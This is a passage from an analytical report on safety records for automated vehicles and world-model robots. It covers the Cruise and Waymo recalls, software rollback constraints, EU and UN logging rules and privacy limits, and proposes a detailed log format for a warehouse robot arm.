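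The third report included the dragging, after General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, had urged a closer review. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone and blamed poor leadership and a belief that the video would speak for itself. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, which also had GM as a client, says nothing about GM's internal discussions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports a federal penalty of $1.5 million.

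### The Cruise recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 units of the driverless software. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. If such crashes occur once per 10 million miles on average, the probability of at least one in 5 million miles is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39 per cent. At one per 100 million miles, it is about 5 per cent. The crash fits the higher rate better, though a single event is weak evidence.

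The affected software dates from October 2021 to October 2023, so Cruise had no recent unaffected driverless version to roll back to. It had parked its driverless fleet on 26 October, and it installed the corrected collision software in its supervised test cars first. Cruise states that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this claim covers only a scenario the engineers already knew. The recall report does not mention the map error.

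### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Waymo's case, the fault came from an August 2025 update to how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus with flashing lights as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Testing the feature with its old inputs would not have revealed this fault.

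The dates come mainly from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive it |
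| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the investigation. On 3 December, the agency also asked Waymo to explain its approach to school buses, with a response due by 20 January, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

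According to Waymo, rolling back to the release before August would have removed the behaviour, but also every improvement made since. Waymo wrote a fix instead and updated the last car 56 days after the first known case.

It is harder to establish whether the fix worked. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reports no collisions. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted 20 illegal passes in the school year. Some of the difference may be passes that led to no citation, had another cause or came after the fix. The magazine Government Technology quotes the district's complaint that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The district described a car that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

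The cars received the fix over twelve days, so a violation on 12 November is evidence against the fix only if that car already had the new version. Assessing the fix therefore requires a date and software version for each incident, and neither the district's total nor Waymo's includes both.

The NTSB, which had investigated the Uber crash, opened its own investigation of the Austin cases in January 2026, so it evidently did not think the recall had settled the matter. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its investigations often take more than a year, so it may not issue a final finding on the cause before 2027.

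Waymo has filed further recalls. One covers 3,791 units, according to NHTSA (2026), because the cars may slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another, for driving at speed through construction zones on freeways.

### UN Regulation No. 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation No. 156, the main international rule on vehicle software updates, did not bind Cruise or Waymo because the United States does not apply it. Where it applies, a carmaker needs an audited software update management system, a set of processes for planning, checking and documenting updates. Before sending an update, the carmaker must determine which vehicles it suits, which other systems depend on the changed one, and whether the change affects anything an authority has approved.

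The regulation identifies approved software by a number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the UN regulation under which the authority approved the function. For example, the identifier for automated lane keeping is R157SWIN because it falls under Regulation No. 157. The carmaker has to change the number when a software change requires an extended or new approval. Smaller changes can keep the old number, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run different software. To find the exact versions, an investigator needs the carmaker's register for that number, which must list the software versions and the data for checking their integrity.

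Recalls do not always identify the affected software precisely. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* from April 2023 gives full version numbers, while the one after the October crash gives only a subsystem and a range of dates.

If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It must also have enough power for that recovery before the update begins. The regulation's restore duty covers only installation failures, so it doesn't apply to Waymo's August release, which presumably installed without trouble before vehicles running it drove past school buses.

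ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), sets requirements for how companies organize software updates, covering the company, the individual project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. A carmaker can use it to get the right package into the right car safely. The safety standards cover whether the software in that package predicts cyclists well.

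### Why new weights need new evidence

Retraining a neural network on school buses changes weights that also help to predict cyclists, so its behaviour can change in scenes that engineers did not intend to affect. They therefore cannot narrow their tests as they would after correcting a line of ordinary code, by tracing which functions use that line.

An average score can hide failures introduced by an update. Suppose the old weights fail in 1,000 of 100,000 test scenes and the new ones in 800. The new model may have corrected 500 failures and introduced 300. The old approval is now misleading for those 300 scenes, because it rests on evidence that the car handles them.

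In a world model, retraining the encoder changes what the numbers in the latent state mean. A safety filter trained on the old latent states may give wrong results on the new ones, and an old decoder may produce meaningless output from them. Engineers therefore have to approve, install and withdraw the encoder together with the predictor and any filter that uses the latent state.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose treating an approval as a region $B$ of tested behaviour and measuring how far the system has moved from it:

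$$\Delta(t)=\inf_{b\in B}\lVert S(t)-b\rVert,$$

where $S(t)$ is the state of the system at time $t$. The distance is zero inside the region. If it exceeds an agreed margin, a review or restriction follows. They concede that nobody can compute this as a single number, so developers would have to monitor several substitutes, such as version hashes and behaviour on fixed tests. A changed hash does not reveal whether the new weights behave differently on the road.

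For models that change often, Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of changes in advance. This could work for small adjustments with a fixed set of tests. It is harder to justify for a fully retrained world model, because the developers would have to know beforehand which behaviour will stay the same.

### A rollback with four moving parts

Suppose a robotaxi company approves version 7 in March and version 8 in June. In July its engineers find that version 8 brakes too late for cyclists who come out from behind parked vans. Version 7 did not have this problem, so they want to go back to it, but other things have changed since March.

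| Part | Change since March | Result of restoring the March copy |
|---|---|---|
| World model's weights | Retrained | The late braking should disappear |
| Map | The city rebuilt a junction | The car plans a route through a lane that no longer exists |
| Camera calibration | A garage replaced the windscreen, and the camera now points one degree further left | An object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres from its true position |
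| Network software | A fix closed a security hole | The hole is open again |

Only the weights should be rolled back, because the old calibration and map no longer match the camera's position and the street. But the company has never tested the March weights with the June map, and the Cruise crash showed that a map error can turn another mistake into an injury. The four parts have two versions each, which makes 16 possible combinations. The testers have approved two, and neither is the one the engineers want, so the March approval does not cover it.

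The security fix creates a different obstacle to a rollback. Without downgrade protection, an attacker who cannot forge the company's signature could still install an old, correctly signed version with a known hole. To prevent this, the car stores a counter $c$ that can only increase, and it accepts a package with security version $v$ only if $v\ge c$. After the June update $c$ is 8, so the car refuses version 7 even when the company's engineers try to install it, because their package is identical to the one an attacker would use.

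Switching off rollback protection for a day would expose the whole fleet. The engineers should instead build version 9 with the March weights, the new map, the current calibration and the security fix. The update system would handle it as an ordinary upgrade. Because this combination needs its own tests, the company should prepare such a package whenever it releases new weights, before an emergency occurs.

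The counter can also prevent the recovery that Regulation No. 156 requires after a failed installation. If the car raises the counter before the new version has started properly, it can no longer return to the old version. The car should therefore keep both versions and raise the counter only after the new one has started and passed its self-checks. An attacker can still install the old version until then, so the interval should be short.

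Version 9 does not solve the problem if the security fix is in the weights. The June weights may have been trained to withstand a printed pattern that makes the March weights fail to detect a pedestrian. Restoring the March weights would then prevent late braking for cyclists but expose pedestrians to the attack, so the security team would have good reason to forbid the rollback the safety team wants. Until somebody trains weights without either weakness, the company can keep version 8 and avoid streets with parked vans, or drive slowly enough there to stop in time. If it cannot show that such a limit is sufficient, it should keep the cars off the road.

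### The record of a rollback

Someone who investigates a later crash has to be able to reconstruct this decision. For version 9, the record could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Late braking for cyclists behind vans: the incidents, their dates and the version each car was running |
| Versions | Exact identifiers and hashes of weights, map, calibration and other software, before and after, for each car |
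| Decision | The names of those who approved it for safety and for security, the time, the alternatives they rejected and any objections |
| Tests repeated | The cyclist scenes, the rebuilt junction, the new camera angle, the safety filter with the old encoder, and the attack that the fix prevents |
| Limits on use | Maximum speed, excluded streets, and the condition for lifting each limit |

Eide and Holt would also require that any confirmed failure leading to a new approval become a test for that approval. The cyclist scenes should therefore stay in the test set for every later version, because the next retraining could otherwise bring back the late braking.

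Waymo's school-bus report contains much of such a record. It gives the trigger, the dates and the two committees that made the decision. Its only statement about testing is that validation was successful, and it lists no restrictions for the weeks when cars without the fix were still driving near schools.

The record should include limits on use because they can define a version as much as the code does. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, describes the affected system as the one before "operational changes made on April 20, 2026". An investigator who compared only software hashes could miss such a change.

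## Records the law already requires of machines and vehicles

Waymo's recall report contains almost nothing about how the company tested its school-bus fix. From 20 January 2027, makers of robots sold in Europe will have less freedom over what they record, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will require the machines to log certain events.

Lawmakers amended the EU Machinery Regulation in 2026 but did not delay the date it starts to apply. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks changes up to 27 July 2026, lists no postponement, only a correction of that date from 14 to 20 January 2027, made days after publication in 2023. Robots placed on the market before 20 January 2027 stay under the old Machinery Directive, which does not require logging.

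### Two logs with different periods

Annex III contains the regulation's health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in the software or in hardware that gives access to critical software, and of any change to the installed software or its configuration.

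Section 1.2.1, on control systems, sets two retention periods.

- **Five years:** a tracing log of the data generated by an intervention, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The period runs from the upload.
- **One year:** data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. This duty applies only to machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and which can work with differing degrees of autonomy. The period runs from the collection of the data.

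Both records are "exclusively" for showing that the machine conforms with Annex III, after a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. The section does not give injured workers, employers or independent researchers access to the records.

The five years run from an upload, so if a technician raises the arm's speed limit in March 2027 without uploading anything, the record of this change has no clear expiry date. The draft standard EN 50742 avoids this problem by setting a flat five-year minimum. But the draft covers only safety-related software and settings. Section 1.1.9 may be broader, because it refers to the software installed on the machine, which could include a planner's weights. A manufacturer that follows the draft might therefore leave out a change that the regulation requires it to record.

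One year is also shorter than the three years an injured person generally has to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, but the manufacturer may already have deleted its decision record, which the Machinery Regulation allows after twelve months.

### Whether frozen weights are self-evolving

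Whether a machine must keep the one-year decision record depends on whether its behaviour is self-evolving, a term Annex III does not define. The researchers trained V-JEPA 2-AC in advance, and the arm does not learn while it works. The arm therefore needs the record if behaviour learned in training counts as self-evolving, but not if the term covers only machines that keep learning in operation.

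The text gives some support to the narrow reading, since it mentions a machine's "learning phase" and the intended evolution of its behaviour over its life. The broad reading fits the purpose better, because an inspector has as much trouble reconstructing a decision from frozen weights as from changing ones.

Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's group of machinery experts endorsed the first four chapters of a new guide on 5 November 2026. One chapter covers section 1.1.9 and the five-year log, but not the one-year record. In October, its editors had still not fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding, so a cautious manufacturer should assume the broad reading.

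Even then the record covers only the safety systems. If a robot maker keeps a learned planner outside the safety function, as ISO 10218 encourages, the one-year record doesn't cover the planner. An authority can then ask for data on the laser scanner's simple, easily understood decisions, but not on the planner's decisions.

### Article 12 of the AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a broader logging rule. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to at least one of the following aims:

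- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody may have substantially modified it;
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after sale;
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses it, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

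These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which already covered cars. Products in that section are exempt from most of the Act, so Article 12 will not apply directly to a robot arm as a machine. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These acts must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Articles 12 and 19, and apply by 2 August 2028.

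EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers benefit because, in principle, they will not need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* is more critical. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

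Social Europe slightly overstates its case when it claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the one-year record is a limited equivalent. Its complaint about a legal gap until August 2028 is also only partly about the move to Section B. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to the same day, so machinery would have had to wait anyway. But the forklift example shows a real problem, because if the one-year record applied, the national authority could request it and the driver could not.

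The delegated acts may leave this unchanged. The list of articles they must reflect includes the provider's duty to keep logs but omits Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. That article requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The factory that runs the arm will have no matching duties unless the Commission or national law adds them.

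It is also unclear whether a planner would count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A planner for moving boxes has no such purpose, and its manufacturer could argue that its failure creates no such danger because the scanner stops the arm whenever the planner fails. That argument is reasonable for collisions but weak for spills of hot liquid, because the scanner cannot detect that a cup is about to tip.

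### Two draft standards for logging

Article 12 largely leaves developers to decide what counts as an event. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, would help them decide. In May 2026, the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC sent it out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. It groups events by the aims of Article 12. The examples in the table are illustrations for a robot arm.

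| Kind of event in prEN 18229-1 | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Events for analysing hazardous situations in which the AI system may present a risk | The safety layer stops the arm just before it reaches a hand |
| Other events for analysing situations that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The camera image becomes too dark |
| Signs of a possible substantial modification | The integrator installs retrained weights |
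| Events for monitoring after sale | Refused movements become more frequent after an update |
| Events that help the deployer monitor operation | The arm tries the same refused movement ten times |

The draft also has clauses on storage, retention, log protection, privacy and continual reassessment of which events to log. The reassessment clause matters for learned planners because developers will discover some of the planners' weaknesses only after sale. But the draft applies to AI systems in every sector and relies on a separate draft for risk management. Two robot makers with different risk assessments could therefore log different events, and neither would necessarily log the futures its planner predicted.

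The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Members of ISO and IEC voted on the draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, in parallel with CEN. prEN 18229-1 includes some or all of the international text in its own requirements. It lists that text with the prefix FprEN, which CEN uses for final drafts, so ISO/IEC 24970 seems to be the further advanced of the two. The international standard appears to cover AI logging in general, with the European one adding the events needed for the AI Act.

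Robot makers could eventually benefit from both. Until machinery has its own harmonized standards for AI, the European Union will presume that a high-risk system conforms with the AI requirements of the Machinery Regulation if it meets the relevant harmonized standards under the AI Act. A draft does not create this presumption, as with EN 50742.

### What an automated car has to store

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires every car approved under it to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records when the automated system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. It also records the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, the start of a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop, severe failures and detected collisions.

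Each entry contains the type of event, the reason if one applies, the date, and the time to within one second. The software version must also be identifiable. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. National or regional law determines how long the data must remain available and who may read them.

The record's main purpose is to establish whether the system or the driver was in control. A separate event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements for the few seconds around a crash.

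A DSSAD in the Uber test car would have recorded the collision in Tempe and the operator's takeover. It would not have recorded that the software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, which was the most informative part of NTSB's evidence. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car stopped and moved off again within about 0.05 seconds. A clock accurate to one second could not have measured that interval, though the entries must still show the order of events.

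The UN's planned global regulation on automated driving systems would require much more. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote planned for June. After a favourable vote, the countries that apply the 1958 treaty on vehicle regulations have six months to object, so the regulation could not have become binding by November 2026.

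The draft requires a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities also audit the company's safety management and have the car tested. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report serious safety events and regular findings. These reports could reveal a fault such as Waymo's school-bus problem across a whole fleet. A safety case written before release gives the developers' general reasons for trusting the planner, but it cannot show why the planner chose a particular action on a particular day.

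### The rules compared

| Rule | Events | Retention | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | National authority, on a reasoned request | Demonstrate conformity |
| Machinery Regulation, decision record | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | National authority, on a reasoned request | Demonstrate conformity |
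| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | At least six months | Provider and deployer; authorities on a reasoned request | Make the system's operation traceable |
| UN Regulation No. 157, DSSAD | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures and collisions | Until overwritten, subject to national or regional law | Set by national or regional law | Establish who was in control |

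These minimum periods apply to different kinds of record, so a longer period does not mean a better record. A five-year record of software versions is of little use for finding out why a robot arm moved towards a person.

### One refused movement of a robot arm

Suppose that in February 2027 a factory buys a robot arm that plans as V-JEPA 2-AC does. On 4 March the planner selects a movement towards the workbench just as a worker steps up to it. The laser scanner measures a distance of 0.70 metres, less than the required 0.77 metres, so the safety layer blocks the movement and stops the arm, and nobody is hurt. The following table shows which facts the law would require to be kept. The last column assumes that the Commission copies Article 12 into the Machinery Regulation and that the arm's AI counts as high-risk.

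| Fact | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | With Article 12, by August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the safety software | Yes, for five years if somebody uploaded it after sale | Yes, as before |
| Time of the refusal | Yes, for one year if the arm counts as self-evolving | Probably, as a hazardous situation |
| Measured and required distances | Probably, under the same condition | Depends on the developer's risk assessment |
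| Version of the planner's weights | Disputable | Probably, if the change could be a substantial modification |
| Movement the planner proposed | Only if it is part of the safety layer's decision data | Depends on the risk assessment |
| Camera image and latent state | No | Not expressly |
| Predicted futures and their scores | No | Not expressly |
| Assumption about the worker's speed | Not in the log; the design documents should contain it | Not expressly |

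For this movement, the planner compared 8,000 predicted futures, 800 in each of ten rounds. None of the rules expressly requires the arm to record any of them, even the one the planner chose. The repair depends on whether the planner failed to represent the worker, predicted that the worker would walk away, or disregarded the worker because its score has no term for harm. An inspector could learn that the scanner worked correctly, but not which of these happened.

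The law would also not require a record when the planner considered a dangerous movement and rejected it by a narrow margin, because no safety system had to act. Developers could learn from such cases that a small change in lighting or weights might lead the planner to choose the dangerous movement.

If the arm had injured the worker, the manufacturer or employer would have had to investigate, and an authority could have asked for more documents. But the investigation could not have recovered a latent state that the computer discarded sixteen seconds later.

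### Cameras that film workers

Keeping every camera image would fill some of these gaps, but it would also create a detailed record of people at work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies wherever a worker is identifiable. It requires a specific purpose and a legal basis, and it forbids employers to collect more data or keep data longer than the purpose requires. The Omnibus leaves these rules in place alongside the AI Act.

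A duty under the Machinery Regulation can justify keeping the data it covers. It does not obviously justify keeping a year of video, because a time, two distances and a stop command are enough to record a scanner's decision. An employer who wants the video would need another legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the workers' interests. Consent is a poor basis, since workers can rarely refuse their employer freely. Systematic filming would probably also require a formal assessment of its impact on privacy.

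A robot that stores latent states instead of images may still be storing personal data. Zholus and colleagues' decoder turns RoboJEPA's latent states back into video, and if a person is recognizable in that video, the latent states are personal data too. Even the distances measured by the scanner can become personal data if a shift plan shows who was working at the bench.

Blurring faces before storage protects workers better, but the stored images then differ from the planner's original input. Investigators who rerun the model on the blurred images may get a different latent state and a different action. A developer could test how much blurring alters the planner's choices, or keep the original images briefly and preserve only those recorded around a refused movement. Preserving only those images loses the slow changes that lead up to an incident, such as a camera drifting out of position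 over several weeks.

The GDPR also restricts using the robot's recordings for a new purpose, as a supervisor might do to see who works slowly. The AI Act's Annex III lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, such a system would have to meet Article 12 in full, while the delegated act for the robot arm, which could injure the same workers, would still be pending.

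The GDPR may give the worker at the bench access to data that the Machinery Regulation does not. People can request a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, subject to the rights of others, so the worker could probably obtain the images in which they appear. The right applies only to data that still exist and would not normally extend to the planner's weights or software.

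## What a log for a world-model robot should record

In the open problems at the end of their survey, Liu and colleagues say that robots with world models should log seven things: assumptions about the state, predicted futures, blocked actions, updates, rollbacks, how the system handled uncertainty, and incidents. No law expressly requires a robot to keep a record of the future its planner predicted before a movement.

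They mention the idea in one sentence without specifying a format, but they advise researchers who test attacks to record the predicted future, the safety layer's decision and the movement that followed for every attacked trial. If a company stores these in three unconnected files, it may be unable to tell which prediction led to which stop. Linking them lets developers count the actions that the model predicted would be safe but that turned out to be unsafe, and distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones that the arm failed to follow.

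Liu and colleagues add that their protocol needs no infrastructure beyond the existing benchmarks. That is true in a simulator, where the position of every object is already available. In a warehouse, somebody has to install a sensor to measure what happened, and it should not be the camera that supplied the prediction.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Their project built test versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then drafted an open standard for such recorders in robots that interact with people, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

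The recorder in the draft stores a description of the robot, its maker and a responsible person once. It then stores dated records of motor positions, sensor readings, camera frames, spoken or typed commands and the robot's decisions. Each decision has a code and, optionally, a reason. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot's work.

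The one-way flow and the draft's practice of storing the robot's clock beside the recorder's own are worth copying. The decision field suits a planner less well, because it holds the robot's next action and has no place for the alternatives or for an action that a safety layer refused. A planner that compares 64 futures chooses the movement with the best score, so there is no reason such as "obstacle detected" to record. Manufacturers could put predictions in the draft's free field, but each would do it differently, and investigators would lose the benefit of a common format.

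The draft proposes recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, which is also too slow. If the planner makes five plans a second, nine out of ten would go unrecorded. The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage to a record, but a robot with a network connection also needs the tamper protection that IEC 62443 requires.

### Assumptions that software can check

The survey's phrase "state assumptions" can mean either the robot's estimate of the present situation or the conditions that must hold for its prediction to be valid, and a log needs to record both. For the conditions, a useful example from the car industry is IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

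IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars have to consider. They cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview by IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. Each assumption is a limit on a physical quantity. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes

$$v(t)\le v_{max},$$

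where $v(t)$ is the pedestrian's speed at time $t$, together with limits on how fast they can turn and how long they take to react. Software can compare such a limit with a measured speed many times a second, which it could not do with a sentence like "pedestrians behave normally".

Choosing $v_{max}$ is hard. In IEEE's review of published measurements, top speeds were 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.0 m/s for joggers, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at intersections and 12.4 m/s for runners, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. The robot arm from the ISO 10218 example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so it would have to keep more than five metres away from a sprinter. Any practical limit leaves some risk, so the log should record the value the developers chose. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how to select and validate the values and update them as a scene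 develops, according to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*).

The standard applies only to road vehicles and excludes errors of perception and prediction. An amendment published in May 2026 adds scenarios and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026), but the working group's page lists the same exclusion for it. Developers of a robot with a world model therefore have to add their own assumptions about the model, such as that the camera hasn't moved since they calibrated it and that nothing blocks its view.

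IEEE's overview gives the example of a monitor that checks whether a planned path takes into account the assumptions about how people nearby will behave. The log also has to record enough to check whether those people behaved as assumed.

### One record for a warehouse arm

Suppose a robot arm moves boxes onto a conveyor in a warehouse. It makes five plans a second. For each plan, the world model predicts 64 futures of 20 steps, each step covering a tenth of a second. A laser scanner, independent of the planner's camera, measures the distance to the nearest person. A breach occurs whenever a person comes closer to the moving arm than the required 0.77 metres, even if nobody gets hurt.

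The arm has just put down a box and is standing still. The planner selects a movement to the right, towards a worker walking past behind a loaded trolley, and the safety layer blocks the movement. The record could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Purpose in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2027, 10:14:07.320, on a clock shared by planner, scanner and motors | Puts events in the right order |
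| Versions | Hashes of the encoder, predictor, readout, safety layer and camera calibration | Links the event to the tests and approval of this exact combination |
| Last change | Package with the weights of release 5, installed on 3 May after problems with release 6; number of the rollback record | Shows whether an update or rollback could explain the event |
| Sensor data | Camera image; scanner: person at 0.74 m, walking at 0.9 m/s | Allows a rerun and provides an independent measurement |
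| Starting state | 1,024 numbers; readout: person at 1.3 m, standing still | Separates errors about the present from errors about the future |
| Assumptions | Nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s: true. Camera in its calibrated position: last check at 06:00. Nothing blocks the camera: no check | Shows which conditions the safety claims depend on and which of them anybody verifies |
| Candidates | 64 futures and the random numbers behind them; three futures in full | Shows what the planner compared |
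| Predicted future | Gripper reaches the conveyor in 1.4 s; person stays at least 1.1 m away | Gives a prediction that the outcome can contradict |
| Uncertainty | Probability of a breach: 0.02% | Makes it possible to measure calibration |
| Proposed action | Move the gripper 0.6 m to the right at up to 0.5 m/s | Shows what the arm would have done |
| Safety decision | Refusal, because 0.74 m is less than 0.77 m | Tests the claim that the safety layer blocks such movements |
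| Motor command | None; brakes on | Confirms that the refusal took effect |
| Observed outcome | Person passed the stationary arm at 0.35 m, 0.7 s later | Completes the pair of prediction and outcome |
| Calculated outcome | If the arm had moved, the gap would have shrunk to 0.05 m | Estimates the danger avoided; a calculation, not an observation |
| Follow-up | Near miss 31: trolley blocked the camera; name of the engineer; second camera on order | Carries the finding back into the hazard analysis |

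An inspector could use this record to find out why the planner chose the movement, which they could not do for the refused arm in the previous section. The planner's starting state puts the worker at 1.3 metres, where the camera last saw them, but the scanner measured 0.74 metres. Nobody had checked the assumption that failed. Because the planner started with the wrong position for the worker, a better predictor of human movement would not have helped, but a second camera might have.

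The diagnosis depends on the readout, a small extra network that translates the latent state into distances. The readout can be wrong too, so engineers have to test it on scenes with measured distances and store its typical error with its version. If the readout produces video, the log should label it as generated, because Liu and colleagues warn that people tend to trust plausible pictures of predicted futures too much.

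The table has separate rows for the proposed action, the safety decision and the motor command because each can be wrong while the others are correct. If the safety layer rejects a movement and the arm moves anyway, the fault lies between the safety layer and the arm. Stanford Law School also recommends preserving all three. It considers near misses as important as accidents because they reveal a hazard before it injures anybody.

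### From 47 gigabytes an hour to 2.2

Each step of a predicted future consists of 1,024 numbers of two bytes each. Keeping every future would take

$$5\times64\times20\times1{,}024\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx13.1\ \text{MB per second}\approx47\ \text{GB per hour}.$$

If the arm keeps only three futures per plan, the total falls to about 2.2 GB per hour. A sensible choice would be the futures of the selected movement, the runner-up, and one movement picked at random from the other 62. The runner-up shows how close the decision was. The random one shows what the model predicts for movements the planner ranked lower, which is useful because the search tends to select movements whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably.

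V-JEPA 2-AC's latent states are 352 times as large as the smaller model's, and storing three futures at the same planning rate would take nearly 800 GB an hour. Five camera images a second, at 200 kilobytes each, add 3.6 GB an hour, more than the smaller model's three futures.

The arm could also store just the starting state, the random numbers and the version, and investigators could recompute all 64 futures from them. The starting states take about 37 MB an hour. But recomputing works only while somebody can still run that version and get the same result. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal plans the arm chooses. Investigators can check whether a rerun reproduces the original results by comparing it with the three stored futures.

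### The false-safe rate

Suppose the safety layer permits 10,000 movements that the world model predicted to be safe, and the scanner records a breach during 12 of them. The false-safe rate is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12 per cent. With so few breaches, this estimate is uncertain, and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.21 per cent. Even with no breaches, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would be 0.03 per cent.

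The interval is valid only if the movements are independent of each other. If the software counted every plan as an action, it would count 10,000 in 33 minutes, and most of those plans would describe nearly the same scene. Counting complete movements is better, but breaches can still cluster. If the 12 breaches happened in three groups of four, each on a day when a trolley blocked the camera, the log contains closer to three independent events, and the interval widens to roughly 0.02 to 0.35 per cent.

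The 0.12 per cent figure also understates the world model's false-safe rate, because it covers only movements that the safety layer let through. Suppose the world model predicted that another 90 movements were safe, but the scanner blocked them because a person was already too close, as in the record above. Counting those errors, the model's false-safe rate is 102 in 10,090, or about 1 per cent, more than eight times as high. A stricter safety layer can lower the first figure without any improvement in the model, so a safety case should contain both.

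### Thresholds, updates and risk estimates

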